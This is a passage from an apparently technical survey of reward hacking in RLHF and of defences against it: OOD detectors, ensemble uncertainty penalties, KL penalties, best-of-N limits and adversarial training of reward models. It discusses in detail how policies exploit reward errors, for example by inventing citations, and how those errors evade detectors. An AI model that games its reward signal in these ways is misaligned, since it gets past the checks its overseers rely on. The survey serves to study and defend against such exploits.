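Later results are more encouraging. *RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 10% for all four of its methods after training on UltraFeedback. Smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident otherwise. The errors for the upper and lower bounds of the predicted probabilities were below 1%, but this is weaker evidence because a lower bound counts as wrong only when it is too high, and an upper bound only when it is too low. A method that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would therefore have no error.

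*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested whether rewards stayed calibrated as a policy changed. A language-model judge scored each answer by its estimated probability that the answer was correct, and these scores were compared with an answer key. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. The answers grew longer without gaining reward. New answers therefore do not necessarily get inflated rewards, at least over a short run on problems with definite answers. Raters' preferences have no answer key, so the same check would require new human judgements.

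### Novelty that affects the prediction

One response is to ignore novelty unless it changes the prediction that matters. McAllister, Kahn, Clune and Levine (2018) developed such a method for robots in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. Its main steps are:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the robot's camera images, and train an ensemble to predict from an image and a planned action whether the robot will crash.
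2. Encode each new image as a cloud of possible codes, draw several codes from it, and decode them. This replaces the image with several versions that resemble the training data.
3. Give every version to every member of the ensemble, and measure how much the predicted risk of a crash varies.

Suppose the robot sees an unfamiliar poster on a wall. The decoded versions may show different walls at the same distance, each with a 5% crash risk, so the robot can carry on. If it sees an unfamiliar glass pillar, half the versions may show a clear corridor with a 5% risk, and the other half may show a wall with a 95% risk. The prediction is then very uncertain, and the robot should slow down or ask for help. Richter and Roy's robot, which used only reconstruction error, would fall back on its safe behaviour in both cases if the images were novel enough.

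McAllister and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real data. Adding the projection onto familiar images improved four standard types of prediction network, some Bayesian and some not. The robot could drive itself more of the time while avoiding the same share of crashes.

The method still depends on what the autoencoder preserves. If every decoded version replaces the glass pillar with an empty corridor, every prediction is a 5% risk and the robot drives into the pillar. A reward learner could similarly rewrite an unfamiliar answer in several familiar styles and compare the scores. This would suit an answer with an unusual layout, but if an answer has invented citations, the rewriting might remove the citations, which are the reason for concern.

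### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a better score can't fix most detectors, because they measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. It argues against feature-based detectors on the premise that a network learns only the distinctions its training task requires. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

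To estimate how much of this failure is unavoidable, the paper trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from a very large image model, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test, though a nonlinear classifier might have done better. Ordinary detectors did worse, largely because they can't identify which features matter. Using the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image were often bad for another.

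Detectors that use a classifier's confidence have a different problem, because confidence in an input's label doesn't show whether the input is familiar. A familiar photograph of several objects can have several correct labels, which can lower the classifier's confidence. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was confident on two unfamiliar datasets, and at the usual threshold the detector classified more than 90% of their examples as familiar.

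The paper makes a related argument against ensembles. With unlimited familiar data, all the plausible models converge and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with a Bayesian classifier, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

A density model that fits familiar inputs better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. The correct density, centred on 0, detects the unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong density centred far to the left reaches 0.92, because it gives larger inputs lower density. Choosing it requires knowing that unfamiliar inputs lie to the right.

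The best reply is that a reward learner's aim is to find wrong rewards, so the paper's own question is also the wrong one. An unfamiliar answer with the right reward doesn't need flagging. Ensemble spread should shrink when more data determine the reward, even for unusual answers. In the linear example from the previous section, 10,000 scores determine the reward of answer B if the true reward is linear. But this reply doesn't help if the reward model's features leave out something that matters, such as whether citations are real.

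The paper also discusses training a classifier with an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. In its experiment, the classifier detected unfamiliar inputs only when they were similar to the unfamiliar examples used in training. In reward learning, answers from the current policy could serve as those examples, but the classifier would then also flag harmless differences, as a density ratio does.

### Is detection learnable at all?

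*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper that proved limits on any detector trained only on familiar data. It defines detection as learnable if a single training method, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

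A detector can't learn which inputs to flag from familiar data alone if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions may overlap. Suppose familiar answers have up to 1,000 words and unfamiliar ones have between 800 and 1,800, so a 900-word answer could be either. Whether to flag it depends on how common unfamiliar answers of that length are, and the familiar data contain no information about this.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable even without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs if three conditions hold: the set of possible detectors has limited complexity, as it does for ordinary neural networks of a fixed size; for any given input, some detector in the set flags it; and the detectors can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. A finite sample then doesn't show where the familiar region ends. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector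 and that different situations need different detectors.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask which extra assumptions make detection possible. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that ruling out overlap is not enough, even with no limit on the detectors' complexity and even if the amount of data needed may vary from case to case.

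But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. If the size of that region is also limited, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples the detector needs, although that number can grow enormously with the number of features. Detection is also learnable without such a gap if one of the two densities varies smoothly.

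A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a plausible assumption for photographs of animals and scans of handwriting. It is much less plausible for a reinforcement learning policy, which starts out familiar and changes in small steps. The unfamiliarity may not even be visible in any single answer. When the policies trained by Eisenstein and colleagues began to write far more lists, each list could have come from the preference data, so only a test on a batch of answers could have detected the change.

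One of the impossibility results does not apply to text of limited length, because the number of possible answers is finite. Fang and colleagues show that detection can then be learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, if the set of possible detectors includes nearly every way of dividing the answers. This is little help in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of length 100.

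### Uncertainty about the training target

The members of an ensemble are usually trained with the same raters, the same question put to those raters and the same loss. The spread of their predictions therefore measures how much separate training runs disagree, and leaves out any uncertainty about whether they were trained to predict the right thing.

Suppose raters like answers with citations but never look them up. Five reward models learn to score an answer by its number of citations, with weights of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The table compares an honest answer with one whose citations are all invented. A careful rater would score the invented one at −5.

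| | 3 real citations | 12 invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Ensemble spread | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Reward minus one spread | 2.95 | 11.81 |
| Careful rater's score | 3 | −5 |

The invented answer's reward is wrong by 17, about 90 times the spread. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the invented answer scores higher until the penalty reaches about 63 times the spread, at which point both answers score zero. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons from the same raters would cut the spread to about 0.02 but leave the error at 17.

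An ensemble's spread can still accurately measure something narrower than whether the reward is wrong, namely how uncertain the reward remains given these raters' labels. It can also reveal a proxy when the labels fit the proxy and the real target equally well, as in the earlier example with accuracy and detail. But in the citation example, the labels favour the proxy, so better training brings every member closer to the proxy.

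A designer can widen the spread by varying the target as well as the random seed. Suppose two of the five members learn from raters who look up citations, and score the invented answer at −5. With the other three at about 12, the spread rises from 0.19 to about 9.3, and the detector would flag the answer. But this works only if the designer has already thought of checking citations and paid for the labels.

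## Does the detector still work when a policy optimises against the corrected reward?

The detector often works less well, because the policy moves towards the bad answers that it misses. Penalties for uncertainty or unfamiliarity have reduced reward hacking in many experiments, but they can't correct an error that leaves the penalty low. New human judgements can correct such errors, and a detector can help choose which answers people should judge.

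### Reject, penalise or ask

An operator can use an OOD score in three ways. The simplest is to reject every answer whose score exceeds a threshold and fall back on a safe default. The policy receives no penalty for an answer just below the threshold, so training can push answers right up to it.

The second is to subtract a multiple of the score from the reward, as Yu and colleagues do in best-of-N selection and InfoRM does during reinforcement learning. This gives a pessimistic reward:

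pessimistic reward = r(x, y) − λ u(x, y)

Here u is the uncertainty or unfamiliarity and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ideally, the pessimistic reward never exceeds the true reward and comes close to it for good answers. A policy whose average pessimistic reward is 5 then has an average true reward of at least 5, however hard it has been optimised. But this is only guaranteed if the pessimistic reward stays at or below the true reward for every answer the policy might find. If the learned reward greatly overestimates one kind of answer and u is small there, the policy can exploit the pessimistic reward just as it would the original.

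The third use is to ask a person to judge the flagged answer. This is too slow for the millions of answers that reinforcement learning may produce, but it is the only one of the three that adds information about the reward.

### Three ensemble rules and one formula

Coste and colleagues combined the scores of an ensemble by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), derived all three from one formula. Let p be the distribution of rewards that the ensemble gives to an answer. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary wants the lowest total:

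r̃ = min over Q of { average of r under Q + β KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

E is the average over the ensemble's members. The adversary's best choice gives each member's score a weight proportional to e^(−r/β), so low scores count for more. If β is very large, changing the weights is too expensive and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and r̃ becomes the minimum. If the rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

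r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the third rule with a multiple of 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten members score an answer 3 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

At β = 0.25, the bell-curve rule gives a reward far below the lowest member score, −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and a few members provide little information about the rest of the distribution's shape.

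A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly. For K members with normally distributed scores, the typical relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Underestimates do the most harm because optimisation selects for them. With five members, the estimate is below a quarter of the true variance about 9% of the time. Among ten bad answers with independent estimates, the chance that at least one gets a penalty based on such a low estimate is 61%.

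Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so the size of the variance penalty needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and don't have to match. They also derive an optimistic version by treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. When the reward estimates are normally distributed, this version gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward. Choosing the cautious version therefore requires a separate argument, which is that optimisation favours outputs whose reward is overestimated, so the errors resemble ones an adversary would choose.

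*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses how the mean of n reward models approaches the average over all possible training runs. It notes that this average may itself be biased, so averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. The paper presents this analysis without experiments.

### What 90% recall is worth under selection

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are bad but get the highest rewards, and a detector catches 90% of them. A randomly chosen answer then has a 0.1% chance of being bad and passing the detector. But best-of-N picks the highest-reward answer that passes, so it picks a missed bad answer whenever the N samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

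| N | Bad answer selected, no detector | Bad answer selected, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47% | 6.2% |
| 512 | 99.4% | 40% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 98% |

The detector would need a recall of 99.8% to keep the chance at 1% with N = 512. AUROC doesn't measure whether a detector meets this requirement, because two detectors with the same AUROC can miss very different shares of the highest-scoring bad answers.

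Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the policy changes. Suppose each update doubles the weight of the bad answers the detector misses, relative to normal answers, and halves the weight of those it flags. After ten updates, the missed answers have grown from 0.1% to about half of the policy's output, and the flagged ones have almost vanished. The detector is unchanged, but its recall on the policy's bad answers has fallen from 90% to nearly zero. An operator who watches only the share of flagged answers would see it fall and might conclude that training was going well.

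### The KL penalty as a comparison of densities

Most reinforcement learning on language models already includes a penalty for unfamiliarity. With a KL penalty, the policy π maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the initial policy. The log ratio compares the answer's probability under two density models, much like the likelihood ratios of Ren and colleagues. If π₀ would write an answer once in a million attempts and π now writes it half the time, the ratio is 13.1 nats. At β = 0.1, that costs 1.3 units of reward.

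The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to others. A bad answer with an initial probability of one in a million would make up about half of the policy's output if its reward were 1.4 higher than every other answer's. The penalty protects against modest overestimates of rare answers, but not large ones.

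Like InfoRM's distance, the penalty depends on how typical an output is of the initial policy, rather than how familiar it is to the raters. The penalty is also the same for a genuine improvement and an equally rare exploit.

### When extreme errors are cheap to reach

Whether the KL penalty can contain reward hacking depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, then for any target average reward, some policy reaches the target with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy.

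The construction moves a little probability to answers with extreme rewards. To raise the average by about 10, a policy could give rewards above 1,000 a probability of 1%, or rewards above 100,000 a probability of 0.01%. The table shows the KL divergence of each policy for a heavy tail, where the initial chance that the reward exceeds t is t⁻³, and for a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Rewards above | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
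|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, more extreme rewards are so much rarer that the divergence stays near 10. With the heavy tail, the policy gets the same average reward with almost no divergence, but it is hardly more useful than the initial policy because 99.99% of its answers are unchanged.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow during ordinary training. They think the failure is more likely if developers cap the divergence at a fixed value, since the policy can then keep raising its reward only by making the same rare exploits more extreme. Bounding the reward prevents the failure but can distort the goal. For example, a trading system whose reward is clipped is penalised no more for a huge loss than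 for a loss at the clipping limit.

Reassuringly, they also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have light or heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 written by a chatbot, and most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter model overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They could search only a tiny part of the space, so more extreme errors may exist.

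Light-tailed errors do not by themselves explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mediocre answers, those with a true reward within one unit of the mean, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. To score above 6, a mediocre answer needs an error of at least 5 to 7, depending on its true reward, which is at most 3.5 standard deviations. An answer with no error needs a true reward six standard deviations above the mean. Mediocre answers therefore reach that score more than a million times as often, and selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, so a check for average bias would not detect the problem.

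### Coverage and the limits of best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much any method can gain from an imperfect reward model by choosing among a policy's answers. Their answer depends on two quantities. The first is ε², the reward model's average squared error on the initial policy's own answers. The second is coverage, which measures how often the initial policy π₀ already writes the answers that a better policy π* would write:

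C = average of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over answers from π*

If good answers make up 1% of the initial policy's output and π* writes only those, in the same proportions, then C = 100. A high C means poor coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that every method falls short of π* by at least a quarter of √C × ε in some cases. Only more accurate rewards or a better initial policy can remove this gap.

For best-of-N, the shortfall is at most of the order of

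R C log(R/ε) / N + √N ε

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as before, which can multiply the average squared error by N. For instance, a reward model that is wrong by 1 on one answer in 10,000 and perfect on the rest has ε = 0.01, which looks excellent. But a pool of 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing an answer it gets wrong.

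Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger than ε when ε is small. Best-of-N is nearly optimal only under a stricter form of coverage, in which no answer is much more likely under π* than under π₀.

Their alternative limits how much more likely any answer can become:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting policy is the best one under a chi-squared divergence penalty, which grows with the square of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. An answer's weight rises in proportion to its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.01, no answer can become more than about 100 times as likely as it was under π₀. An answer that π₀ produces once in 10,000 attempts would appear at most about 1% of the time, however large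 N is. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the factor could be as large as e¹⁰⁰.

The capped method uses no separate detector. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-N on the small language model Phi-3-Mini at N = 8,192, using the best β for each test. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers, with the capped method first and best-of-N second.

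| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The gain was clearest on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, and many of the other differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with one correct final answer favour best-of-N. Like Yu and colleagues, they chose among sampled answers and did not train a policy on the adjusted reward.

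### Penalties tested on trained policies

Training a policy is a harder test, because the policy can adapt to the penalty over many updates. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it:

J = μ / (1 + λ(α σₘ + β σₕ))

Here μ is the average of several networks' estimates of an action's future reward, and σₘ is the spread of those estimates. The term σₕ is the spread of the rewards three simulated annotators give the action. The agent takes the action with the highest J.

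In a small grid world, one square was a trap that gave a visible reward of 4 but counted against the agent under the true objective. The real goal gave 10. An ordinary agent visited the trap 16.2 times per episode, with a visible return of 57.8 and a true return of −19.8. With the discount, trap visits fell to about zero, the visible return fell to 9.1, and the true return rose to −4.0. In a larger grid with three traps, visits over the last 100 episodes fell from 4,290 to 274 (93.6%).

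Singha also removed parts of the method. The policy still visited the trap 14.8 times when the ensemble's spread did not affect the score. Discounting by the networks' spread alone reduced this to 4 visits, and discounting by the annotators' spread alone reduced it to 9.

These results are weaker than they look from the percentages. Singha programmed one annotator to mildly favour traps and another to rate them erratically, so the annotators' disagreement marked the traps by design. Real raters may agree about an answer that fools them all. The true return also stayed negative, so there is better evidence that the agent learned to avoid the trap than that it learned to do the task. Dividing also has the wrong effect on negative values. If μ is −10 and the denominator is 5, J is −2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. Singha also tested simulated walking robots, but no language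 models.

For language models, how the training algorithm processes rewards can matter as much as the penalty. Pan and colleagues examine GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly an update raises or lowers an answer's probability. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the reward model gives the worst one 10. The mean is then 4, so the update raises the probability of the worst answer and lowers that of the other three.

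| True reward | Advantage with correct rewards | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.34 | 1.70 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 1.34 | −0.28 |

A single error makes the update discourage all three better answers. To counter this, Pan and colleagues use their uncertainty estimates in policy training, and they report less reward hacking and better answers than with strong baselines.

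*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also works at the level of the policy update. It calculates how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to change the sign of an answer's advantage. That distance is the size of the advantage divided by the distance between the answer's features and the group's average features. An advantage of 0.5 could change sign after a shift of 0.1 if the answer's features are 5 units from the average, but only after a shift of 1 if they are 0.5 units away. Unusual answers therefore need a larger advantage to be equally trustworthy. The paper also shows that averaging the advantages over a Bayesian posterior for these weights gives the same update as using one set of weights, so a cautious update has to use the posterior's spread.

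A developer can also apply the worst-case rule without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on different parts of the preference data, computes an implicit reward from each, and optimises the lowest. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts each policy's average implicit reward on data that policy was not trained on, to account for the arbitrary constant in the implicit reward for each prompt.

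### Finding the errors first

If optimisation finds the errors that a detector misses, a developer can run an optimiser in advance and use those errors as training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trains a policy to write answers that score above the usual level on a target reward model but very low on a second one.

The search succeeded against three leading reward models. In 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, human judges agreed that the answers it found were worse than the paired answers. Many had obvious defects. The weaknesses mostly differed between reward models, which is encouraging for ensembles whose members come from different sources.

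Disagreement alone was a poor guide to bad answers. In a test with a gold reward model, 93% of the answers found were among the worst by the gold score. The share fell to 16% when the search weighted both reward models equally and so looked only for a large difference between their scores. Two reward models can both give an answer a high score and differ only in how high.

The paper's uncertainty score had a correlation with the gold score of −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from the search. A penalty based on it would therefore add mostly noise early in training and become informative only once the policy reached strange answers. But the search's version of the uncertainty score subtracts several times the second model's reward, so part of the stronger correlation may come simply from that reward tracking quality fairly well.

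The developers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained the reward model again. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model improved for two to three times as many steps before declining, although their best quality was only slightly higher. In the synthetic tests, they did at least as well as policies trained on an ensemble's mean or on its mean minus its spread. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

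No person labelled the new pairs, so the method assumes the second reward model is right whenever the two models strongly disagree. If the second model underrates an unusual but excellent answer, retraining teaches the target model to underrate it too. The search also can't find answers that both models overrate, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Choosing what to ask people

Human labels avoid that assumption, but only if people see the answers that need checking. Ensemble disagreement did not help Gleave and Irving choose which answers to label. *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, reports more success with an energy-based OOD score. The method sends examples that the score flags as likely misjudgements to an oracle, a trusted source of labels, and uses the labels to update both the reward model and the policy. This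 improved the policy on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, and the reward model on RewardBench.

Gleave and Irving could choose only from comparisons that already existed. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, create the examples instead. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model of how situations unfold. It then searches for an imagined sequence of events τ that maximises

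J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p is the generative model's probability and J measures how useful a label would be. The method takes turns with four versions of J:

- **Disagreement** between the members of an ensemble of reward models.
- **High predicted reward**, which brings up behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
- **Low predicted reward**, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour to the training data.
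- **Distance from examples already labelled**, which helps early on, when the ensemble's disagreement is still inaccurate.

A person labels the events as good, neutral or unsafe, the ensemble trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats. The density model serves the opposite purpose here to the one it serves in a detector. It keeps the examples realistic enough for a person to judge, while the ensemble and the other measures push them away from what is already known.

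In a navigation task, the agent started in one corner of the map during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. Methods that labelled only the agent's behaviour in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time in testing. ReQueST generated hypothetical positions near the trap and requested labels for them. Its reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. The agent planned its actions using the ensemble's average reward with no penalty for disagreement, so the improvement came from the labels.

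The best value of λ depended on the task. In the navigation task, success required λ = 0, which allows sequences that are impossible under the generative model. In a car-racing game, where training and testing conditions were alike and odd images were hard to interpret, it was best to keep every sequence feasible. The labels in all these experiments came from simulated users who applied the true reward without mistakes, even to strange images. A human rater might misjudge a long, peculiar answer from a language model, and the reward model would then learn the mistake.
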